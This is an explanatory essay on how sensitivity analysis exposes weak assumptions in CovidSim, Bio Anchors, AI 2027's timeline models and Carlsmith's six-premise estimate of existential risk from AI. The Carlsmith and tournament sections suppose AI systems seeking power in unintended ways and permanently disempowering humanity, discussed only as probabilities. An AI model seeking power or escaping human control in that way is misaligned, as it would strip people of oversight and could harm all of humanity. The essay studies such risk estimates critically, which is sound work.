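What modellers find depends on which assumptions they vary. Parametric uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, such as how fast computing grows. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's form, such as whether growth is steady or accelerates. Scenario uncertainty is doubt about the conditions, such as which restrictions a government will impose. A modeller can vary every parameter without learning anything about whether the model's form or assumed conditions are right.

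### One input at a time, or all at once

The simplest method is to change one input and hold the others fixed, but this misses interactions between inputs. In the timeline formula, a thousandfold gap between required and present compute closes in 3 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Widening the gap to a millionfold adds 3 years, and slowing growth to fourfold adds 2. Making both changes adds 7 years rather than 5, because slower growth adds more time when the gap is larger.

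Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and then works out how much of the spread in the results comes from each one. Its usual measure is the first-order Sobol index:

S = Var(expected output once the input is known) / Var(output)

The variance, Var, is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the two gaps in the example are equally likely, and so are the two growth rates. The four possible answers are 3, 5, 6 and 10 years, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 6.5. Someone who knew the size of the gap would expect 4 years if it was small or 8 if it was large, and those two values have a variance of 4. The gap's Sobol index is therefore 4/6.5, or 62%. For the growth rate, the expected answers are 4.5 and 7.5 years, which gives an index of 35%. The last few per cent come from the interaction between the two.

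A Sobol index also depends on the range the modeller allows for each input. If the modeller fixes the growth rate at a single value, its index is zero, however much the growth rate matters in reality.

### The 940 inputs of CovidSim

Edeling, Crommelin and colleagues used global analysis to examine how much uncertainty in the parameters of CovidSim, the program behind Report 9, affected its results. They did not change the program's structure. A Royal Society modelling initiative commissioned the study, which came out in February 2021.

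They counted 940 parameters in the input files. Many, including most of the vaccination parameters, had no role in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial modellers, the team picked 60 to vary, then ran exploratory simulations and kept the 19 that made a noticeable difference. They had little idea which values were most likely, so they treated every value within about 20% of the baseline as equally likely.

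Even 19 inputs are too many to test in every combination, since trying three values of each would take more than a billion runs. The team used an adaptive method that starts with one value of each input and adds more only for the inputs found to change the answer, which reduced the work to 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios on a supercomputer in Poznań.

Both scenarios came from Report 9. They combined case isolation and household quarantine with social distancing and school closures that switched on and off depending on how many new patients entered intensive care each week.

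| | Strict scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Share of variance from the top three inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Share from all 19 inputs, acting separately | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Relative spread of the inputs, on average | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Relative spread of the predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
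| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

Inputs with a relative spread (standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 20% produced death tolls with a relative spread of about 40% or 60%. This is unsurprising because epidemics compound. If each case infects 10% more people than expected, there are 61% more new cases after five rounds of infection.

The same three inputs had the most influence in both scenarios: the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), how far social distancing cut contacts, and how long people with symptoms took to isolate. The latent period mattered only in the first weeks. The other two inputs described human behaviour. The parameters for geography and places had little effect.

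The published figure was also a poor summary of what the program could produce, and the range of results would have mattered to a minister planning hospital beds. In the strict scenario, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths, but the average across the runs was nearly double that, and a few runs were five or six times as high. In the looser scenario, a single run with the default inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other reasonable inputs could shorten that to under 200 days.

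Recorded deaths in Britain fell outside even this wide spread. They rose earlier than in either scenario and lay well above the strict one. The looser scenario came closer, but its range didn't include the data either. The team concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed, and that matching the recorded deaths required changing the scenario as well as the parameters. However, Ferguson and colleagues had never claimed that these runs would predict deaths over the following months.

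Edeling and Crommelin deny that their results count against modelling, and they credit CovidSim with showing the government that it would need several measures at once. They object that the numbers had no error bars. But their own error bars covered only uncertainty in the parameters, and would have misled anyone who took them for the full uncertainty. The same caution applies to an AI forecast that comes with thousands of simulated futures, because all the simulations share the same model structure.

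### Bio Anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known compute-based timeline before *AI 2027*. TAI stands for transformative AI, and most people call the report Bio Anchors. It uses the same two quantities as the timeline formula, a required amount of compute and a rate of growth.

Cotra estimated the requirement by treating the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. It isn't obvious which computation to count, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes six hypotheses, the "anchors" of the title. One uses the computation a single brain does between birth and adulthood. Another uses the computation all animals' brains have done over the course of evolution. Nematode worms account for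 so much of that total that Cotra could leave out every other animal. A third assumes an AI with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The last three assume a network that computes about as much as a brain, and differ in whether it must learn from tasks that last seconds, weeks or years.

Cotra weighted and combined the anchors. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the resulting range covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the other half of the model, which came from forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040.

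Critics mostly attacked the anchors, the strangest part of the method. Even Cold Takes' sympathetic summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, counts the large number of assumptions against the method's reliability. But the anchors did little to distort the median. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the estimate.

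Cotra's forecast was off mainly because it underestimated the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold growth a year, while Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's figures, puts the actual rate at 10.7-fold. Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices but forecast that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

Analyzing the errors one at a time shows how much each mattered. The review puts the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table divides that distance by the yearly growth, as if growth were constant.

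| Inputs | Growth of physical compute | Algorithmic gain | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast in 2020 | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 22 |
| Compute corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 12 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithms alone takes almost nine years off the timeline, while making the target a thousand times easier takes off only about five. The width of the anchors still affects the range of dates, because 20 orders of magnitude take 36 years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth. An assumption can therefore have little effect on the median but account for most of the uncertainty around it.

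Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress was a weak point in the report, citing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and less time spent on them than on any other main component. The main source, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition, found that the computation needed to match a famous 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability nobody has yet produced. The argument was sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that it is faster at the frontier.

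A formal sensitivity analysis probably would not have caught this. Cotra discussed which parameters mattered and gave readers a tool for changing them. But the model used single values for the gain from algorithms and the fall in hardware prices, as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out two years later. A Sobol index measures how much an input's variation contributes to variation in the result, so it would have been zero for both. Partly because these values were fixed, the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

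The ranking of inputs also depends on whose doubts go into the analysis. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated some of the same quantities. Their estimates of spending changed the model's output the most, but Cotra's own estimate of spending later proved nearly right.

*Takeoff speeds update* (2025) repeats the exercise on researcher Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors, which also accounts for AI's help with its own development. Davidson's model originally predicted that AI would be able to do all economic work by about 2040. Newer figures for compute and algorithms, which put growth at about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, move the date to late 2034. Keeping the old growth rates but assuming that AI could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024 moves it to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028, slightly later than the sum of the separate shifts would.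 The growth figures rest on data, but the 2.5% assumption, which moved the date further, is a judgment that the post describes as hard to ground empirically.

More recent evidence suggests that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the figure in the table. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 training operations. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 in 2023, and growth of 3.6-fold a year would have raised that to about 9 × 10^26 by 2026. So physical compute, at least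 at one leading company, has grown more slowly than the corrected table assumes, and better algorithms have compensated. This counts against Astral Codex Ten's claim that the improvement since 2020 came mainly from giant data centres. It also matters for the next forecast, because the money and electricity that limit data centres are not the main limits on algorithmic progress.

### A curve that reaches infinity

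*AI 2027* bases its timeline on a measured trend instead of the brain. The simpler of its two timeline models starts from METR's 80% time horizon, 15 minutes in early 2025, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland set that threshold at ten years of human work, about 20,000 hours. Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, set it at a month and a half, or about 250 hours.

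In nearly half of the simulations, the horizon grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The median length of the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the second took 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and t approaches 45 months. An unlimited number of doublings fits into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. In general, the time until the curve reaches infinity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, which here is 4.5/0.1.

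The starting horizon does not appear in that result. A computational physicist who writes as titotal, and who read the forecast's code as well as its text, made this point in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). On this curve, an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

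The larger practical problem was that the forecasters gave the 10% no range, although they gave the first doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The table shows the effect of using other percentages, starting from 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months and no speed-up from AI.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
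|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Changing the 10% to 5% makes the horizon infinite after 90 months, and changing it to 15% does so after 30. Varying the first doubling time across its 80% range moves that point between 25 and 90 months. By fixing the 10%, the forecasters left out an uncertainty about as large as the main one they included.

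The two threshold columns reflect a disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic, who differed by a factor of 80 on how capable a superhuman coder must be. Under exponential growth, that difference moves the forecast by 28 months. On the accelerating curves, the shift is only 8 months at 10% and 4 months at 15%. An accelerating curve therefore makes the forecast look robust to doubts about the milestone, but that apparent robustness comes from the choice of curve.

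The forecasters replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They accept the mathematics of the nanosecond example but reject titotal's setup. They argue that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This fixes the example. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and if each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, the curve would take some 160 years to reach infinity. But the 10% still determines the date for an AI that starts at 15 minutes.

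### The case for acceleration

Two arguments for superexponential growth survived the exchange. One is that an AI better than humans at every coding task, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve must become vertical before that point. METR's own researchers had made a similar argument.

The forecasters define the horizon relative to people, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to succeed often enough at everything people can do. Titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon absurd, since it would mean completing a task that takes a human forever. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might rise to 10,000 years but would still be finite. Both objections treat the horizon as a measure of how hard a task is in itself, and the forecasters'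 argument is stronger under their own definition. They allow, though, that an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer, in which case even a superhuman AI would have a finite horizon.

The other argument is that doublings should get easier as tasks get longer, because the skills they require change. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and catching mistakes. An AI that has learned those skills for one long project can use them on the next. Titotal doubted this for language models because they learn from examples, and tutorials for short tasks are common while records of year-long projects are rare.

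Neither argument supports applying the 10% from the first doubling onwards. Growth could be exponential for years and still approach an asymptote later. Lifland tested this by estimating how hard different doublings would be, then working out what curve his estimates implied. He expected marked acceleration to begin at tasks that take weeks to months, so the published curve accelerates too much at short horizons. He looked for a better function that was about as simple, didn't find one, and kept the old form.

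The original text suggested that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this favoured a superexponential curve. Titotal pointed out that earlier release makes recent progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to drop the point. The forecasters also agree that the faster growth since 2024 is poor evidence for continuing acceleration, because it could equally be a one-time switch to a faster exponential.

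### Tests against the past

A backcast runs a model backwards from its starting date and compares the result with earlier measurements. It's a lenient test, because the modellers have usually seen the data already, but if a model fails it, they should explain why.

Titotal extended the model's median curves back in time, including the allowance for AI speeding up research. The superexponential curve missed METR's data badly, and the exponential curve fitted it loosely. The allowance multiplies the pace of research, and a value of 1 means no help from AI, so it should never be lower than 1, but the model gave about 0.6 for 2022.

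The cause was a bug in how the program interpolated between the present multiplier, 1.1, and the one for a superhuman coder, 8.5. At the halfway point, it used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had intended to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives 1.87. The published model therefore greatly overstated how much AI would help at that stage, and fixing this alone moved the median date nine months later.

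With the fix, the superexponential curve fits the past well and the exponential one fits the earliest points worse than before. A rough check without any multiplier also favors the superexponential curve. In METR's data, GPT-3, released in mid-2020, has an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds, almost nine doublings below 15 minutes. When the curves are extended backwards, those doublings take 69 months on the superexponential and 40 on the exponential. They actually took about 57. The forecasters call their good fit largely luck, since they hadn't run the test before publishing. They also put little weight on models as old as GPT-3, which METR had to measure with a different set of tasks.

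Titotal also fitted the superexponential formula to METR's data directly. In the best fit, the first doubling took 4.6 months and each later one was 8.4% shorter, which is fairly close to the forecasters' guesses. But a gentler accelerating curve, also with three adjustable numbers, fitted just as well, and eleven data points are too few to show which curve is right. By 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite horizon, while the gentler one gives a horizon of a few months.

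*AI 2027*'s second model included a sensitivity test that could not have failed. The model started from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR on which the forecasters put the best human's score at 1.5. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the AI scores. Such a curve needs a ceiling, and they guessed 2.0. They then tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast hardly changed. As titotal observed, all of those ceilings are above the human score. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5.

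The forecasters replied that they had made an informed judgment, based on METR's estimates and the scores people had already achieved. That is a fair reason to reject a ceiling of 1.4 for the tasks themselves. Fitting the ceiling to the data would have been worse, because the unconstrained fit levels off at about 0.5, while METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. But a range that stops short of the value at which the answer changes can't show that the answer is robust. The forecasters have since clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from their model. The fitted curve had only informed the model's dates, rather than supplied them.

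Titotal's last example was a set of six curves, each of which could be said to fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. Titotal endorsed none of them.

| Curve | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024 and 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
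| Gentler accelerating curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The forecasters liked this and said it would have fit on their own blog. No superhuman coder had arrived by August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues revised their dates, which counts against the first two curves. The fifth curve is based on a doubling time of seven months, but METR has since measured much shorter ones of three to four months. The third curve has done best so far, though eighteen months of data would look much the same if the trend were about to bend up or down.

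### What changed in the later models

According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029 once the forecasters fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller ones. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters describe a shift of this size as normal for the field and stress that 30% is still a serious possibility. Both points are reasonable, but readers of the original could not have known that the median could move by more than two years without any news about AI.

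Lifland had already given the 10% a range in a June 2025 update, and had let acceleration begin at a randomly chosen horizon in many of the runs. Titotal thought the random horizon was arbitrary, and objected more broadly that a model with nine or more parameters is too complicated for so little data. The forecasters replied that if they left factors out, they would have to adjust for them by intuition anyway, and that putting a number on each is more transparent. That defence works only if every guessed number has a range that reflects how uncertain it is.

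AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) rebuilt the model. Its central assumption is that each doubling is 8% easier than the last, but users can choose exponential growth instead. With median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, five years later than in the old model's superexponential case. About one of those years comes from new parameter estimates, another from slower expected growth in computing and staff, and another from recognising that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. The largest part, about two years, comes from expecting less help from AI before the milestone. The old model had assumed, without its makers noticing, that research doesn't get harder as the easy discoveries run out.

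So the argument over the 10% was about an important assumption, but the feedback from AI to AI research mattered at least as much. The shape of the growth curve also matters. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and changed nothing else, the date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030.

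By August 2026 the group had accepted part of the criticism. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone and people disagree strongly about how much growth will accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, and they use AI companies' revenue as a third method. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods give similar dates. He takes some comfort from this because he guessed the inputs before seeing the results, but the group admits that it may have unconsciously leaned towards values that confirmed its views.

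The simple version of the uplift method has only three inputs, so anyone can find out which one affects the result most. The table starts from Kokotajlo's values and changes one input at a time, using alternatives that the group mentions.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None (uplift of 2 today, milestone at 20, doubling every 5 months) | 21 | May 2028 |
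| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Milestone at an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Present uplift matters most in this forecast, and the definition of the milestone hardly matters, unlike in the time horizon forecasts. The range for uplift, from 1.04 to 4, comes from two flawed sources. The high end is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate it. The low end is the bottom of the range from a METR experiment that METR considers biased downwards, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Researchers could measure uplift now, unlike the compute needed to match a brain or the horizon of a superhuman coder, and a better experiment would narrow the forecast more than any refinement of the curve.

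## Test estimates of the probability of catastrophe

No experiment can measure the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called P(doom), so every estimate of it depends on judgment. Some people name a figure. Others split the question into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them, which at least lets readers see where the number comes from and test it with a calculator.

### Carlsmith's six premises

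*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a widely discussed paper written for Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The estimate concerns systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans based on an accurate understanding of what power would gain them. The table calls these systems "advanced planners". Each probability in it assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

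| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced planners become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
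| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate is therefore about 5%. He called the figures unstable and asked readers to treat them as tentative, but he preferred them to phrases like "significant risk" because numbers make it easier to see where people disagree.

Probably no one can judge premises like these to within ten percentage points. Adding ten points to each, with the last capped at 100%, raises the result to 13%, while subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.6%. Moving them all in the same direction is a fair test because someone who is too pessimistic about one premise is probably too pessimistic about the others. The two premises at 40% affect the result most, since ten points is a quarter of 40% but only about a tenth of 95%.

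Carlsmith tested the estimate with low and high values for each premise and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them changed. Raising every premise by about seven percentage points would have been enough to produce the increase.

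### Dependent premises and missing routes

Multiplying is correct only if each probability takes full account of the earlier steps, and people find that hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three safeguards fails with 90% probability, and if it is easy, each fails with 10%. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The true chance that all three fail is 36.5%, because if the first fails, control is probably hard. The second then has an 82% chance of failing, and if it fails too, the third has an 89% chance.

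Carlsmith acknowledged this risk. He also acknowledged that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, again gave about 5%, but Carlsmith admitted that this was weak reassurance because he was already used to the longer version. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the report years before *AI 2027*, gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%.

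The estimate also depends on whether the steps in the chain lead to catastrophe or to safety. Four steps with a 70% chance each give a 24% risk if all four must happen to cause a catastrophe, but a 76% risk if all four must happen to prevent one. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, complained in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith had asked how the world might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, which Lifland thought biased everyone's estimates downwards.

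A chain of conditions also covers only the disasters that meet every condition. Carlsmith described the 5% as a lower bound because someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a less capable system might seek power. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also excludes cases in which people use AI to seize power for themselves, which many would count as doom.

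### What an average hides

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median estimate is about 3%, the ordinary mean about 17%, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, about 1%. Removing the lowest estimate nearly triples the geometric mean but raises the ordinary mean only from 17% to 18%. The choice of average therefore affects the reviewers' combined estimate more than most of the premises do.

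Forecasters have argued about whether to average estimates with the geometric mean or the simple mean. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a contest essay, gave a best estimate of about 1.6%, and a commenter objected that it had greatly overstated the case for the geometric mean. Another participant in the discussion defended the geometric mean as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for simple means.

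Comparing where people disagree is more informative. The company Good Judgment gave Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table uses the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
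|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Halfway through the sequence of estimates, the superforecasters' cumulative probability is twice Carlsmith's. The two are close on the chance of a trillion-dollar AI failure, which the superforecasters put at 10% and Carlsmith at 14%. Most of the gap in the final figures comes from their different estimates of how likely such a failure is to grow into a permanent loss of human control, and how likely that loss is to be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last question as largely one of ethics, where forecasting skill doesn't help.

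When the superforecasters directly estimated the probability of the whole chain, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The bias against long chains may explain part of that difference. The difference is also partly arithmetic, because the forecaster with the median estimate for one premise rarely has the median estimate for the next. Carlsmith shifted only slightly towards the superforecasters, because he found their written arguments unpersuasive and their record on long-range questions is limited.

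### A tournament about human extinction

The largest attempt to settle such differences by argument is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together superforecasters and experts on the various risks. There were 169 participants, about half from each group, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Some of them supplied the estimates of Bio Anchors' inputs.

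*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers collected forecasts in stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and after a second debate everybody submitted individual forecasts again. The organisers offered money for persuading others. They also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

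These are the final estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is eight times the superforecasters', but the experts' own upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile. The institute wrote that few people changed their minds. This is weaker evidence against the usefulness of debate than it seems, because one participant commented under Carlsmith's post that their own subgroup had barely argued.

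The institute then arranged a longer debate among 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. Resolving one of the best short-term questions the institute could find would close only about one point of the 20-point gap, on average. News about AI's near-term economic effects dominates public discussion of AI but would hardly change either group's estimate.

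Track records also don't show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer work collects forecasts without a debate. In May and June 2026 it surveyed a standing panel, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' answers under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In September it launched a dashboard of four leading AI models' answers to similar questions, which *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes. The survey and the dashboard both asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a much lower threshold than extinction.

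| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore disagreement about timelines, so the catastrophe forecasts share the weaknesses of timeline forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the panel, reports that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a single median shows.

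The four AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. This range is narrow for the subject, but the models were probably trained on much the same writing about AI risk, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is not yet known how much of that skill carries over to unusual ones.

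### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency, but no comparable theory covers AI progress and politics. The forecaster can then rely only on personal judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

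A good forecasting record is almost no evidence that someone can estimate the probability of rare events. A forecaster who habitually puts one-in-a-million risks at 1% could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% confident of telling them apart, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

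Critics also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe, and attributes this to gaps in their knowledge. Either explanation could produce this correlation, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

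"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" makes a separate political argument. It holds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess is not such a reason. One example is limiting the open release of AI models, which would burden particular companies and researchers. The essay supports policies that would do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

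The usual reply is that a decision about a risk still relies on an estimate, even if nobody states it. Carlsmith wrote that people's actions often express bets about the future even when nobody has made a forecast. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 2%, since half of 2% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. A government that rejects the rule to save money is acting as if the chance is lower, or as if the rule wouldn't work. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends putting probabilities on rare and unprecedented events, including for policy.

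This reply shows that some estimate is unavoidable, but not that the published ones are good. If opinions about the $1 trillion disaster ran from 0.12% to 20%, as they did about existential catastrophe in the institute's debate, they would fall on both sides of the 2% threshold and wouldn't settle whether to adopt the rule. If the rule cost $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.02% and even the sceptics should accept it. Very rough estimates are therefore enough to justify cheap precautions but useless for deciding on many expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position on cheap precautions, but also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that the risk could be high as well as low, and that policies should also hold up if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of the evidence makes this objection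 hard for them to answer.

Another reader raised the problem, which affects both camps, that people who give a figure for P(doom) seldom say which precautions they are assuming. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and engineers were sure to deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection for that reason. For AI there is no obvious baseline, because companies work on making their products controllable anyway.

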